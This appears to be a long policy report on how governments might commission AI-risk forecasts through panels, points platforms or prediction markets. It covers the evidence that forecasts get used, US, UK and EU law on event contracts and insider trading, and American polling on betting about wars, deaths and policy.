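There is little public evidence that they have, and RAND's review of its 2024 work contains none. Hürriyet Daily News mentions the start-up Mantic's work for the British government, but not what the work was or whether anyone acted on it. Defenders of forecasting say that its users have included British ministerial teams and important committees, large charitable funds, and safety teams at AI companies. Some forecasters add that they can't discuss much of this work publicly. Outsiders can't check these claims, though they may well be true.

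The Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting tried to make forecasts easier for officials to use. In February, it launched a competition based on its forecasts for five AI scenarios, including autonomous weapons and AI's effect on jobs. Entrants received a four-page template like the ones officials use to advise ministers, and had to set out the options and recommend one. The 29 papers submitted included one on British policy for autonomous weapons and another on India's exposure to a crash in the AI chip market. Judges with government experience in Britain and the United States marked the papers.

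The organiser argued that an official may have 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation, so a long report on technical risks is of little use. The format seems much better suited to government than a web page of probabilities. But no minister had commissioned the papers, and the centre planned to take the best ones to decision-makers only afterwards. The competition showed that people could write policy advice around a forecast, but it did not test whether ministers would follow that advice.

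Some experienced forecasters think the money has been wasted. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* is a post by a former top-ranked trader on Manifold who also made tens of thousands of dollars on Polymarket. He wants the effective altruism movement to stop paying for forecasting, even though he would gain status if people considered it useful. He mainly objects that supporters ask how forecasting could improve decisions, instead of starting with a problem and looking for the best way to solve it. He later guessed that about $100 million had gone into forecasting, though he hadn't added up the grants.

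A practitioner makes a related complaint in *Why forecasting fails decision makers*. Funders preferred to pay for more research and platforms, and his team struggled to get money to continue its work with decision-makers. He writes that even organisations that promote forecasting rarely use it for their own grants. In *Forecasting in Policymaking*, fp21, a think tank on American foreign policy, doubts that a public platform would change officials' beliefs, since they could pick the forecasts that support what they already think. It also considers building forecasts into early-warning systems for a few high-priority issues.

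Supporters reply that forecasts need to improve very few decisions to be worth their cost. If a panel costs $1 million a year and the hospital measure is worth $30 million, one such purchase every thirty years would cover the panel's cost, provided the ministry wouldn't have made it anyway. Three or four such purchases would cover the critic's $100 million. Supporters also point out that few people demand this kind of proof from other policy research, which probably influences most decisions only slightly.

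The arithmetic is right, but it would justify almost any cheap source of advice. After more than a decade of government platforms, someone should be able to name a few decisions that forecasts improved, and secrecy can't fully explain the lack of examples. The critics have a strong case against paying for general platforms in the hope that officials will visit them, but a weaker one against forecasts that a department requests for a particular decision, because hardly anyone has tested that approach properly.

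A department could cheaply test whether forecasts change its decisions. Officials could write down their preferred option before and after seeing a forecast. The department could also include forecasts in a random half of its briefs and compare the decisions. If forecasts made no difference to officials' choices after 50 or 100 briefs, the department could stop paying for them.

### Forecasts that change what happens

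Officials who act on a forecast may make it wrong. Suppose a panel gives each of 100 possible attacks a 20% chance, and the government responds with measures that prevent a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have happened. About 15 will happen instead of 20, and the panel will seem to have exaggerated the danger. DARPA raised a similar problem when it cancelled its market in 2003.

Sometimes no single published forecast can be right. Suppose a hospital attack has a 5% chance without the $20 million measure and a 3.75% chance with it, and the government always buys the measure when the forecast is above 4%. If the panel forecasts 5%, the government buys the measure and the chance falls to 3.75%. If it forecasts 3.75%, the government does nothing and the chance stays at 5%. The panel can avoid this problem by publishing two forecasts, one with the measure and one without. The government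 should compare the forecast without the measure to its threshold. The organiser should then score only the forecast for the policy the government chose.

Forecasts can also help to bring about what they predict by influencing decision-makers, markets or public opinion, as Pérez-Ortiz (2024) warns in *From Prediction to Foresight*. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about the pace of progress in computer chips. The industry then used it to plan research and investment, and companies believed they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

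An official forecast of rapid AI progress could attract investment or persuade a rival country to spend more. A forecast of slow progress could make a government complacent about safety. One panel would probably have little influence on investors, who already hear bold predictions from AI companies regularly. Its forecasts might matter more to other governments, which could read a forecast of rapid progress as a sign of what the sponsor was planning. A ministry could keep a few sensitive forecasts private for a fixed period and then publish them with their accuracy scores, so that it couldn't hide the inaccurate ones.

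## Who could lawfully fund and run such a programme?

A US agency could lawfully pay for nearly all the forecasting described so far, provided nobody stakes money on the answers. Once people can win or lose their own money, federal derivatives law applies, and state gambling law may apply too. A bill that passed the Senate in November 2026 would stop licensed exchanges from listing contracts on war or death, probably including contracts on the number of deaths caused by AI.

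### Five ways to pay

| Route | Main US law | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Internal platform with points | Ordinary spending and ethics rules | The public |
| Grant to a university or research body | Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act | Forecasts mainly for the agency's own use |
| Prize competition | America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010 | Prizes for most foreigners, and for officials forecasting as part of their job |
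| Purchase of forecasts | Federal Acquisition Regulation | Most large contracts without competition |
| Subsidy to a licensed exchange | Commodity Exchange Act | Contracts that the CFTC finds contrary to the public interest |

An internal platform is the simplest option legally. An agency can let its own staff forecast for points, as the intelligence agencies did for ten years, and forecasting for points with no cash value is not betting.

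Whether an agency uses a grant or a contract depends on its purpose. It can give a university a grant to support a platform for the public's benefit, but if it mainly wants answers to its own questions, it has to sign a contract, usually after inviting other suppliers to compete. Small purchases are exempt from competition, so an official could buy a few hundred AI forecasts at $8 each without much formality.

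Two further laws apply to panels. The first, the Paperwork Reduction Act, requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it puts the same questions to ten or more people outside the government, even if answering is voluntary. Approval often takes months, too slow for a panel with new questions every month. The agency can ask the budget office to approve the general plan first and then clear each set of questions quickly. A university with a grant can usually avoid the process if it writes the questions itself, but not if the agency dictates them.

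The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when an agency seeks advice from a group that it sets up or controls and that includes outsiders. The agency must then write a charter, balance the membership, announce the meetings and normally open them to the public. These requirements would be awkward for a Delphi panel, whose members are supposed to be anonymous. Federal rules exempt groups whose members advise individually, so a panel whose members answer alone has a good claim to exemption. The claim is weaker if they debate first and the organiser publishes one combined probability, since that looks more like advice from the group. An agency can reduce the risk that the Act applies by letting a contractor choose and manage the panel. The CIA is exempt from the Act, and the Director of National Intelligence can claim an exemption on national security grounds.

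Under the prize law, only US citizens, permanent residents and organisations based mainly in the United States can win. This excludes many good forecasters and AI researchers. A university that runs a contest with grant money may have more freedom over who can win. If it rewards traders with raffle tickets, entry should be free, because states generally define a lottery as paying for a chance at a prize.

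Whichever route it uses, an agency can't promise money that Congress hasn't provided. An automated market maker suits this rule because the agency can set aside the largest possible loss at the start. Questions about the distant future are harder to fund because most agencies get money for one financial year and have five more years to pay the bills they incurred in it. Money from the 2027 budget couldn't be spent after September 2032, so a market on AI in 2035 would need money that doesn't expire.

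### The exemptions for Iowa and PredictIt

Two academic markets took real money for years without an exchange licence. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a proposal for new rules, dates the first requests for guidance on such markets to the early 1990s. In 1992 and 1993, CFTC staff wrote to the Iowa Electronic Markets that they would not recommend enforcement action, on the understanding that the market was small, academic and non-profit. PredictIt, a political market set up by Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand, got a similar letter in 2014, which limited each person to $850 per contract and each contract to 5,000 traders.

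These letters did not change the law, and staff could withdraw them. In 2022 staff withdrew PredictIt's letter, saying that PredictIt had broken its conditions, and told the market to close by February 2023. Some of its traders sued, and a federal appeals court kept it open while the case continued. PredictIt's operators have since obtained a full licence to run an exchange.

A university could ask CFTC staff for a no-action letter to run a small AI market, but relying on such a letter for a ten-year programme would be risky. The stakes would also be too low for serious research. An $850 limit would cover the engineer's $511 stake in the earlier example, but not the roughly $12,400 that the specialist had to stake to earn $2,000. CFTC staff have less reason to make exceptions now that licensed exchanges exist.

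### The public-interest test

Congress gave the CFTC authority over futures and swaps, contracts whose value depends on something else. The statutory definition of a swap includes contracts that pay out depending on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Anyone who offers such contracts to the general public has to register as an exchange. A public agency that opened its own real-money market would probably need a licence or an exemption too.

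A licensed exchange can list a new contract after certifying that it follows the rules, without waiting for approval. The CFTC can then review it. Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Proposes New Rules for Event Contracts on Prediction Markets* describes the proposed review as a sequence of steps:

1. Is the contract based on an event of the kind the law covers?
2. Does it "involve" terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity that is illegal under federal or state law?
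3. If so, would listing it be contrary to the public interest?

The exchange has to withdraw the contract only if the CFTC answers yes at every step. The law firm Cahill says the CFTC's existing 2011 rule bans contracts in the five categories without defining them or specifically requiring the last step. Nearly every attempt to apply the rule has led to a dispute.

The CFTC's June 2026 proposal would define gaming and have the agency consider, in the last step, how much useful information the price provides, whether the contract threatens the integrity of the market, and whether the exchange can police it. The first factor would help a sponsor of AI markets, whose main argument is that the prices are informative. Mayer Brown's *Sports Speculation and the Public Interest* (2026) lists contracts that would generally fall outside the test, including those on economic indicators, elections and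 awards.

Under the CFTC's proposed rules, an exchange could offer a contract on when a leader will leave office through electoral defeat, resignation or natural death, but not through war or assassination, according to PYMNTS's *CFTC Proposes New Rules For What’s Allowed on Prediction Markets* (2026). A single prohibited outcome can therefore rule out a whole contract unless the exchange excludes that outcome in the resolution criteria.

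Shaw (2026) argues in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets* that the proposal would treat the agency's failure to review a contract as approval, which could make it harder for a future commission to protect the public. The change would give the sponsor of a long-running AI market more certainty, but it would also protect badly designed contracts.

The CFTC sent a final version to the White House on 20 November 2026. *CFTC's Prediction Market Plan Under White House Review* (Jarvis, 2026) confirms that it is a final rule. The White House was still conducting its pre-publication review in late November, so the published wording could differ from June's.

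### The DEATH BETS Act

The CFTC can currently choose to allow contracts on war, but the DEATH BETS Act would remove that choice. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the bill in March 2026 (U.S. Senate, *Discouraging Exploitative Assassination, Tragedy, and Harm Betting in Event Trading Systems Act*, 2026), and the Republican John Curtis later co-sponsored it. The Senate narrowed the bill's wording before passing it. The right-hand column below follows Project Euthyna's *Senate passes DEATH BETS Act* (2026), a summary drawn from congressional records.

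| Subject | Banned in the March text | Banned in the text the Senate passed |
|---|---|---|
| War and terrorism | Any contract that "involves, relates to, or references" terrorism, assassination, war or a similar activity | Contracts that expressly reference terrorism, assassination, war, US military operations or a similar activity that the CFTC adds by rule |
| Death | Any contract that involves, relates to or references an individual's death, or correlates closely with it | Contracts that, when listed, are reasonably expected to resolve "principally based on the death of an individual" |

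The March text might have covered a contract on the price of oil during a war. Whether the narrower version covers such a contract depends much more on how the exchange words it, although Grigera Naón (2026), in *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill*, notes that a contract could still break the rule on death without mentioning death. In a statement reprinted in the Standard-Examiner's *Sen. Curtis applauds Senate passage of bills* (2026), Curtis says that a substitute amendment also leaves the law on other event contracts, including those on gaming, unchanged.

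The Senate passed the bill by voice vote on 19 November 2026. The House has until the session ends on 3 January 2027 to pass it, according to This Week in Gambling's *US Senate Passes DEATH BETS Act*. If it does not, the bill's supporters would have to start again in the new Congress. They would have a reasonable chance there, since the bill has bipartisan support, and Democrats, the industry's loudest critics, won both chambers in November.

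The ban would apply only to entities registered with the CFTC. An expert panel could still estimate the chance of a war or a mass killing, and officials could forecast these events for points on an internal platform.

### Three sample contracts

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on contracts like the ones below, so this analysis is based on the texts. An exchange's lawyers might disagree with it.

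A contract on a benchmark score might pay out if METR publishes a 50% time horizon of at least 40 hours by the end of 2027. This should be lawful, because a test score doesn't involve war, crime or gaming, and the DEATH BETS Act wouldn't affect it. The remaining difficulty is manipulation. An exchange must not list contracts that are easy to manipulate, and the law covers only events beyond the control of the people trading. METR and the companies whose models it tests have some control over the result, so the exchange has a legal reason to exclude their staff from trading.

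A contract might pay out if an attack by an AI system closes the emergency departments of ten hospitals for three days. Breaking into a hospital's network is normally a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so the contract would probably "involve" illegal activity and reach the public-interest step. This is less clear if an AI agent broke in without anyone intending it, because the Act punishes people who act knowingly or intentionally.

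The CFTC would then have to weigh the value of an early warning against the chance that a hacker would buy "yes" and carry out the attack. A contract on the total number of attacks in a year, with a low limit on stakes, would be more likely to win approval, because one hacker would have less influence on the result. The DEATH BETS Act probably wouldn't ban either version, even though patients might die in an attack, because the contract would settle on hospital closures. An exchange should still avoid phrases like "act of war" in the resolution criteria. The CFTC could later decide that cyberattacks are similar enough to terrorism to ban.

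Existing law has no separate category for accidental deaths, so a contract on whether an AI incident will kill more than 1,000 people might avoid the public-interest test if it covered only accidents. The test would apply if the contract also paid out on a terrorist attack. Under the DEATH BETS Act, an exchange probably couldn't list either version.

An exchange could argue that the contract is allowed because the Act refers to "an individual" and so covers only bets on a particular person. This argument seems weak, because US statutes normally treat the singular as including the plural, and it would be strange to forbid a bet on one death but allow a bet on a thousand. An exchange could also argue that the contract depends mainly on whether AI was to blame, but few exchanges would risk their licence on that.

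A sponsor could replace the death toll with a financial loss, such as $10 billion of damage. The version that passed the Senate would probably permit this, while the March text might have banned it for correlating too closely with deaths. But a software failure could cost $10 billion without killing anyone, and a biological weapon could kill many people while causing little financial damage, so a government that wants the probability of mass deaths should ask a panel.

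### Officials and insiders

Since 2010, the Commodity Exchange Act has barred employees of federal departments and agencies from using non-public information from their jobs to trade in these markets, or passing it to others for that purpose. The STOCK Act extended the ban to members of Congress in 2012. A separate conflict-of-interest law generally prevents executive-branch officials from working on matters that affect their finances. An official who held contracts on an AI accident could therefore break this law by helping to investigate it, even if she had no non-public information when she bought them.

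The Senate has banned its members from betting on prediction markets. The ban does not cover traditional gaming or sports betting. According to a statement from Senator Padilla's office, *Senate Adopts Padilla Amendment to Resolution Prohibiting Senators from Betting*, the Senate also urged the House, the executive and the courts to adopt similar limits. A government that wants its own officials to forecast AI should reward them with points instead of money.

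A CFTC anti-fraud rule prohibits people outside government from trading on information in breach of a duty to keep it confidential. An AI company employee who bets on an unreleased model's score would probably break this rule. The company itself might not, because derivatives law generally allows a business to trade on what it knows about its own affairs. Farmers rely on this when they sell their crops in advance, but it would damage a market on one company's next model. A public sponsor should therefore make the exchange's rules stricter than the law and bar both the company and its staff from trading in that market.

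These rules are hard to enforce without knowing who is trading. Federal prosecutors have charged a soldier, Gannon Ken Van Dyke, with using advance knowledge of an American operation in Venezuela to win more than $400,000 on Polymarket. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start on 7 December 2026. A separate federal rule will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). Kalshi has said it will ask some users to name their employer, which would help enforce a ban on trading by AI company staff.

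### Federal regulators against the states

States say many event contracts are gambling and need state licences. The CFTC says it has exclusive jurisdiction and that federal law overrides state restrictions on the exchanges it regulates. The dispute is mainly about sports contracts, but the result could affect every contract on the same exchange.

Federal appeals courts disagree on whether sports contracts are swaps. According to the National Law Review, the Third Circuit found that the contracts before it probably were, while the Sixth and Ninth Circuits found that the ones before them probably weren't. These were early rulings on which side was likely to win. In response, the CFTC adopted an interim rule in autumn 2026 that leaves ordinary sportsbook and casino bets to the states and tribes. It also proposed to state explicitly that event contracts are swaps, including those on sport, politics,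 culture and weather.

The Block's *CFTC prediction market rules advance to White House review* (2026) reports that 44 attorneys general oppose the CFTC's rulemaking and that New Jersey has asked the Supreme Court to decide who has jurisdiction. It also reports that the federal government has sued several states, including Utah, Arkansas and Louisiana.

AI contracts are in a stronger legal position than sports contracts because a major cyberattack or a jump in AI capabilities has obvious economic consequences. For a football match, the CFTC has to point to ticket sales and broadcasting to argue that there are any. A Supreme Court ruling against sports contracts might therefore not affect AI contracts. But if the Court gave the states broad power over event contracts, an exchange might have to turn away traders in some states. A federal sponsor should make sure it can recover unspent money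 if that happens.

### Britain and the European Union

In Great Britain, the Gambling Act 2005 defines betting to include a wager on whether almost anything will happen, so a company that matched people's bets on AI would normally need a betting licence from the Gambling Commission. If the contracts counted as investments instead, the company would need permission from the Financial Conduct Authority, which in 2019 permanently banned the sale of binary options (contracts with a fixed yes-or-no payout) to ordinary consumers. A real-money market for the public would therefore be easier to run under gambling law than under financial regulation.

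The Gambling Act has no equivalent of the American test for war and terrorism, but it does make cheating a crime. In 2025 the Gambling Commission charged 15 people with cheating over bets on the date of the 2024 general election. Civil servants and company staff who bet on AI with inside information could face the same charge.

A British department could still run a free, points-based platform like Cosmic Bazaar, or buy forecasts under ordinary procurement law. To subsidise a betting exchange, it would probably need the Treasury's consent, which government spending rules require for anything novel or contentious. It would also have to follow the law on subsidies to businesses, which has a lighter procedure for a company that receives no more than £315,000 over three years.

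The European Union leaves most gambling law to its members, so a real-money market might need a separate licence in each country, and some countries might refuse one. If a national regulator treated the contracts as financial instruments, EU rules on investment firms and insider dealing would apply instead. Most national regulators have also banned or restricted binary options for consumers. A member state that subsidised an exchange would have to consider EU state aid law, which generally exempts up to €300,000 per company over three years. That would cover a pilot about the size of the one Fradkin and Karger proposed, but not their full project. The European Commission could avoid most of these problems by paying for a panel or offering prizes for accurate forecasts with no entry fee, which its own financial rules allow.

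## How would the public and politicians react?

An expert panel that published probabilities about AI would probably cause little controversy, but a government market that paid people when AI caused deaths would probably cause outrage, as the Pentagon's market did in 2003. Both are guesses, because no pollster is known to have asked about a government market on AI risks. The closest evidence comes from the United States, where pollsters have asked about commercial prediction markets and several bets became scandals in 2026.

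### Gambling or investing?

In an Ipsos survey of 2,363 American adults, 61% said that buying event contracts on prediction markets was closer to gambling, and 8% said it was closer to investing (American Institute for Boys and Men, *Most Americans see prediction markets as more like gambling than investing*, 2026). Only 4% thought the markets were good for society.

The answers depend partly on the wording. The National Council on Problem Gambling (NCPG, 2026) asked 2,045 adults a similar question, but first explained that the markets use the "wisdom of the crowds" to set prices that represent probabilities. This time, 45% chose gambling and 27% chose investing. The two surveys offered different answer choices, so the explanation may not account for the whole difference. Even with the explanation, 84% of respondents wanted consumer protections like those for gambling.

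Many of the other polls have sponsors with a stake in the result. Kalshi's *Nationwide Survey Results* reports that 70% of voters think Americans should be able to "invest in specific outcomes", such as a change in the price of gold or the result of an election. Mentioning gold and calling the bet an investment encourages people to agree. A coalition called Gambling Is Not Investing paid for a survey of 15,029 adults, described in ReadWrite's *Americans view prediction markets as gambling, survey says* (2026). 81% of respondents called sports contracts gambling, and 70% still did when the question mentioned that the platforms call them investments. If that is right, a government would gain little by giving a market a more respectable name.

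Opinion is also less settled than these figures suggest. In Verasight's *What Americans think about prediction markets* (2026), 45% of 2,000 adults thought the markets did more harm than good and 17% thought the opposite, but 38% weren't sure. In Harty and Cousens's *Americans Oppose Unfair Prediction Markets Usage, Even if Few Are Following It* (2026), 71% of 1,000 registered voters had recently heard little or nothing about the markets. Just over half wanted them to be legal in some form, and 18% wanted a complete ban.

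Estimates of how many people use prediction markets differ widely. Harty and Cousens surveyed an online panel and report that 14% of voters, and 39% of men aged 18 to 34, bet on the markets at least sometimes. Gallup (2026) telephoned 2,201 adults and found that only 2% had bet on something other than sport in an online prediction market in the past year. Gallup's figure is lower partly because it excludes sport, and people who join online survey panels may also be more likely to bet online. Gallup's figure is the better guide for an AI market, which would have very few existing customers to defend it.

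### What people would ban

Americans object much more to betting on some subjects than on others. The polling firm Public First asked which bets should be legal in a survey for Politico's *Poll* (2026). Blockport's *Americans Oppose Election Prediction Markets, Poll Finds* gives the detailed results.

| Subject of the bet | Should be legal | Should be illegal |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | 53% | 23% |
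| Weather | 46% | 24% |
| Elections | 30% | 44% |
| Outcomes of wars | Not reported | 57% |
| Acts of terrorism | Not reported | 64% |

People would probably react to a contract on an AI system's test score more as they do to one on the weather, and to a contract on deaths from an AI-assisted attack more as they do to one on terrorism. Nobody has tested this, and many people might dislike any bet connected with AI.

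Bets on government decisions are unpopular too. *Most Americans oppose betting on elections, government events, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds* (2026) reports a poll of 4,506 adults in which 63% opposed betting on policy announcements or decisions and 9% supported it. This is a problem for decision markets, which rely on bets about policy. For bets on American military action, 65% were opposed and 8% were in favour.

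Politicians therefore risk little by attacking such bets. In the same poll, 69% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans opposed betting on elections. Blockport counts more than 25 federal bills on prediction markets in 2026, and Minnesota has banned many kinds of contract. The Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act without a recorded vote. The industry has allies in the Trump administration, but makes most of its money from sport and would have little reason to put political effort into a small AI market.

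### Why money makes it worse

Philip Tetlock, who later ran the Good Judgment Project, and his colleagues studied how people judge someone who weighs something sacred against money. In an experiment published in 2000 as *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. They condemned him if he chose the other needs. They also thought worse of him if he saved the boy after long deliberation than if he did so at once. In another version, the administrator had to choose between two dying boys, and participants thought better of him if he took his time.

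Tetlock calls a choice between lives and money a taboo trade-off, and a choice between some lives and others a tragic one. The experiment was about a hospital budget, so it may not fully apply to forecasts, but it suggests that patiently explaining how the government puts a price on mass death could make a minister look worse. She would do better to explain that the forecasts help her choose between two ways of saving lives. This explanation is easier to give for a panel than for a market, where some people visibly make money.

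The economist Alvin Roth calls a transaction repugnant if some people want to make it and others want to stop them, even though it doesn't harm the objectors directly. In *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (2007), he observes that adding money can make an acceptable act repugnant. People admire someone who gives a kidney to a stranger, but almost every country forbids selling one. The same may be true of forecasting. An epidemiologist who says that a pandemic has a 2% chance of killing a million people is doing her job, but she would seem ghoulish if she stood to collect $10,000 if they died.

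Such feelings can change. Roth notes that many people once found life insurance repugnant because it put a price on a death. In 2015 Julio Elías, Nicola Lacetera and Mario Macis reported an experiment with 3,417 Americans in which support for paying organ donors rose from 52% to 71% when participants read about the benefits of a regulated system. A government could try the same approach with a market on AI risks, but its argument would be weaker. More kidneys would save identifiable patients, whereas a market might forecast no better than a well-run panel.

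### The scandals of 2026

Polymarket listed a contract on whether a nuclear weapon would be detonated, then withdrew it. This is the closest parallel to a contract on an AI catastrophe, because in both cases a trader could profit from a disaster that killed thousands of people. A public sponsor that did the same would lose the forecast and seem to admit that its critics were right.

Kalshi ran a contract on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would leave office, which attracted $54 million in trading, according to This Week in Gambling. After he was killed, Kalshi cited a rule that excluded death and declined to pay traders who had bet that he would leave. Grigera Naón reports that this caused a dispute with the traders, and the contract still became an example in the campaign against such markets. An AI contract on financial damage could run into similar trouble. If an AI-assisted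 attack caused $10 billion of damage and also killed patients, few people would care that the contract's terms mentioned only the damage.

The criminal case against the soldier Gannon Ken Van Dyke raises a different problem, because he allegedly helped plan the event he bet on. Infobae's *La defensa del exmilitar acusado de apostar con información sobre la detención* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse him of making 13 bets worth about $33,000 between 27 December 2025 and 2 January 2026. The bets were linked to an American raid on Venezuela and the fall of its president, Nicolás Maduro. American forces seized Maduro on 3 January, and Van Dyke allegedly gained $409,881.

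He has pleaded not guilty to five charges, including wire fraud and commodities fraud. At a hearing in early December, his lawyers argued that he couldn't have known the bets were illegal because nobody had faced such charges before. The judge, Margaret Garnett, replied that there is always a first time, and said the trial would have to settle whether his bets were swaps under the Commodity Exchange Act. According to The Straits Times' *Soldier claims military bets on secrets is common, US says*, prosecutors expect him to argue that other military personnel commonly made such trades. ABC Audio's *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026) reports that his lawyers also dispute that New York is the right place for the trial. As of 3 December, the trial was due to begin on 7 December.

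An acquittal on one of these legal points would probably do little to reassure the public. Verasight's *Most say officials shouldn't trade on prediction markets at all* (2026) reports that 68% of 1,000 adults wanted to ban officials from trading even when they have no inside information. A ministry that invited its staff to bet money on AI incidents would go against that view, even with carefully drafted rules.

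Large bets can also put pressure on the people whose work settles them. Goodell Ugalde's *How Markets Price Reality* describes how the Israeli journalist Emanuel Fabian published a minor report about a missile strike near Jerusalem, then learned that it had become central to settling more than $23 million of bets on Polymarket. Staff at METR or the AI Security Institute could face similar pressure if their test results decided a large AI market. Low limits on stakes would reduce this risk.

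### Would a different design cause less offence?

A government could replace the market with a panel. Only renaming the market would probably achieve little, judging by the survey about "investments", and would look dishonest once a reporter worked out how it operated. A real panel would start with more goodwill. In a survey of 2,000 Americans by Scripps News and Talker Research, 56% didn't trust prediction markets to predict events accurately. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 76% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public interest. These questions measure different things, and people may trust AI researchers less than scientists in general. A panel should be about as accurate as a market, since well-run polls have matched markets, but it would exclude anyone the organiser hadn't invited.

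Using points instead of money would remove the traders' winnings, which are the main cause of offence. The government platforms that followed the Pentagon's market had no cash stakes and caused no uproar, but this is weak evidence because few people had heard of them. With a subsidised cash market, a newspaper could truthfully report after a disaster that taxpayers' money had been paid to people who bet that it would happen. But points wouldn't compensate traders for expensive research.

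The polls give the clearest support for asking about capabilities instead of harms. In the Scripps News survey, more than 70% of people were concerned about gambling on elections or military operations, compared with 49% for sport. But a health minister can learn little about hospitals from a forecast of an AI's test score. A useful compromise may be to ask about safety milestones, such as whether every leading AI company will let outside experts test its models before release. Some traders would still profit if the companies refused, but no payout would depend on people dying. A panel has less need to avoid questions about deaths, because its members earn the same fee whatever happens.

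It is harder to say whether a government should keep the forecasts internal. An internal platform gives critics less to attack, and the intelligence agencies' market ran for a decade on a classified network. But leaked forecasts of disasters could cause more anger than published ones, because people would ask why officials had hidden them. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from correcting mistakes or checking the forecasters' record. A sensible compromise would be to announce the programme and its less sensitive questions at the start, then publish the forecasts after a delay. No experiment shows how people would react to this.

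The choice of host probably matters, though the evidence comes from only a few cases. The Pentagon's market suffered from sharing an office with John Poindexter's surveillance programme. An intelligence agency funded SciCast, but a university ran it and its questions were mostly about science. A defence agency would be a poor host for an AI programme, since people could easily suspect that it wanted the forecasts to help build weapons. An independent host would arouse less suspicion, but it might lack access to secret information and have no official committed to using its work, as happened with INFER.

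A commercial exchange seems the politically riskiest host for a publicly funded market. The president's son Donald Trump Jr has business ties to Kalshi and Polymarket, according to the Reuters/Ipsos poll report. If a federal agency subsidised either company, Democrats, who will control both chambers of Congress from January, could accuse the agency of enriching the president's family.

A government could test most of these choices before funding a programme. A pollster could describe an AI forecasting scheme to 800 people and randomly vary five details: whether it is a market or a panel, uses money or points, covers harms or capabilities, is public or internal, and is hosted by a university or a defence agency. The descriptions would have to avoid impossible combinations, such as a panel that trades for money. About 400 people would see each version of each detail, enough for roughly an 80%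 chance of detecting a ten-point difference in support. Half the sample could also read a hostile newspaper headline first, to test whether a minister could rely on that support after bad press.

### Objections from AI politics

Some politicians and companies would call any programme that published forecasts of AI risks alarmist, and even a correct forecast of a rare disaster would look like a false alarm in most years. People already misread ordinary forecasts. A forecaster quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review complains that they round a 70% chance up to 100%. Some newspapers could report a 3% chance of extinction as a prediction of doom, while others could treat it as proof that the danger is negligible.

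The public may be more open to warnings than politicians expect. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew reported that 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Many people might therefore find a panel of AI researchers too complacent rather than too alarmist.

People might also suspect AI companies of controlling the panel. Pew found that 59% of adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. More than half of the AI experts Pew surveyed shared each doubt. If company staff sat on the panel, a low forecast of harm would look like an attempt to avoid regulation. A high forecast could also look self-interested, because large companies can afford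 to comply with strict rules that would ruin small competitors. Publishing the results with and without the company staff's forecasts would help, but each side of the debate could still quote only the figure it preferred.

A published list of dangers might also give attackers ideas, depending on how much detail the questions contain. A criminal would learn almost nothing from a forecast that attacks will close ten hospitals, since everyone knows that hospitals are vulnerable. But if the forecast is that attacks will triple when one named safeguard fails, he learns which safeguard to attack. The organiser should have security specialists review the questions and keep any that reveal specific weaknesses private, even though outsiders then can't check those forecasts.

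### The best case for a market

Defenders can fairly point out that a small bet doesn't make a disaster more likely, and that a good forecast might help prevent one. Society already lets investors buy shares in weapons manufacturers, whose profits may rise in a war. In March, Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, called contracts on conflict a "complicated question" but defended them as a source of useful information, according to Grigera Naón. Polymarket also says that more than 90% of visits to its site are to look at markets rather than to trade, which, if true, means that most people who use the forecasts are not gambling.

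A market is also easier to defend against the charge of capture. Officials choose a panel's members, so they can pick people likely to give a convenient answer. Anyone who meets a market's rules, including a critic whom no ministry would invite, can trade against a price that seems too reassuring. Younger people may find this persuasive, since 67% of Generation Z respondents in the Scripps News survey trusted prediction markets to forecast accurately, compared with 44% of all respondents. People who dislike exchanges that advertise sports betting may not object to a small public market with no advertising, no fees and a $50 limit on stakes.

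These are good arguments for open participation and published forecasts, but a free platform that uses points could provide both. Defenders of cash stakes would have to show that money improves the forecasts enough to justify offending the public. That seems possible for questions about AI capabilities, where a large subsidy could pay for serious research. It is much less likely for rare disasters, where public anger would be greatest and a trader who corrects the price earns very little.
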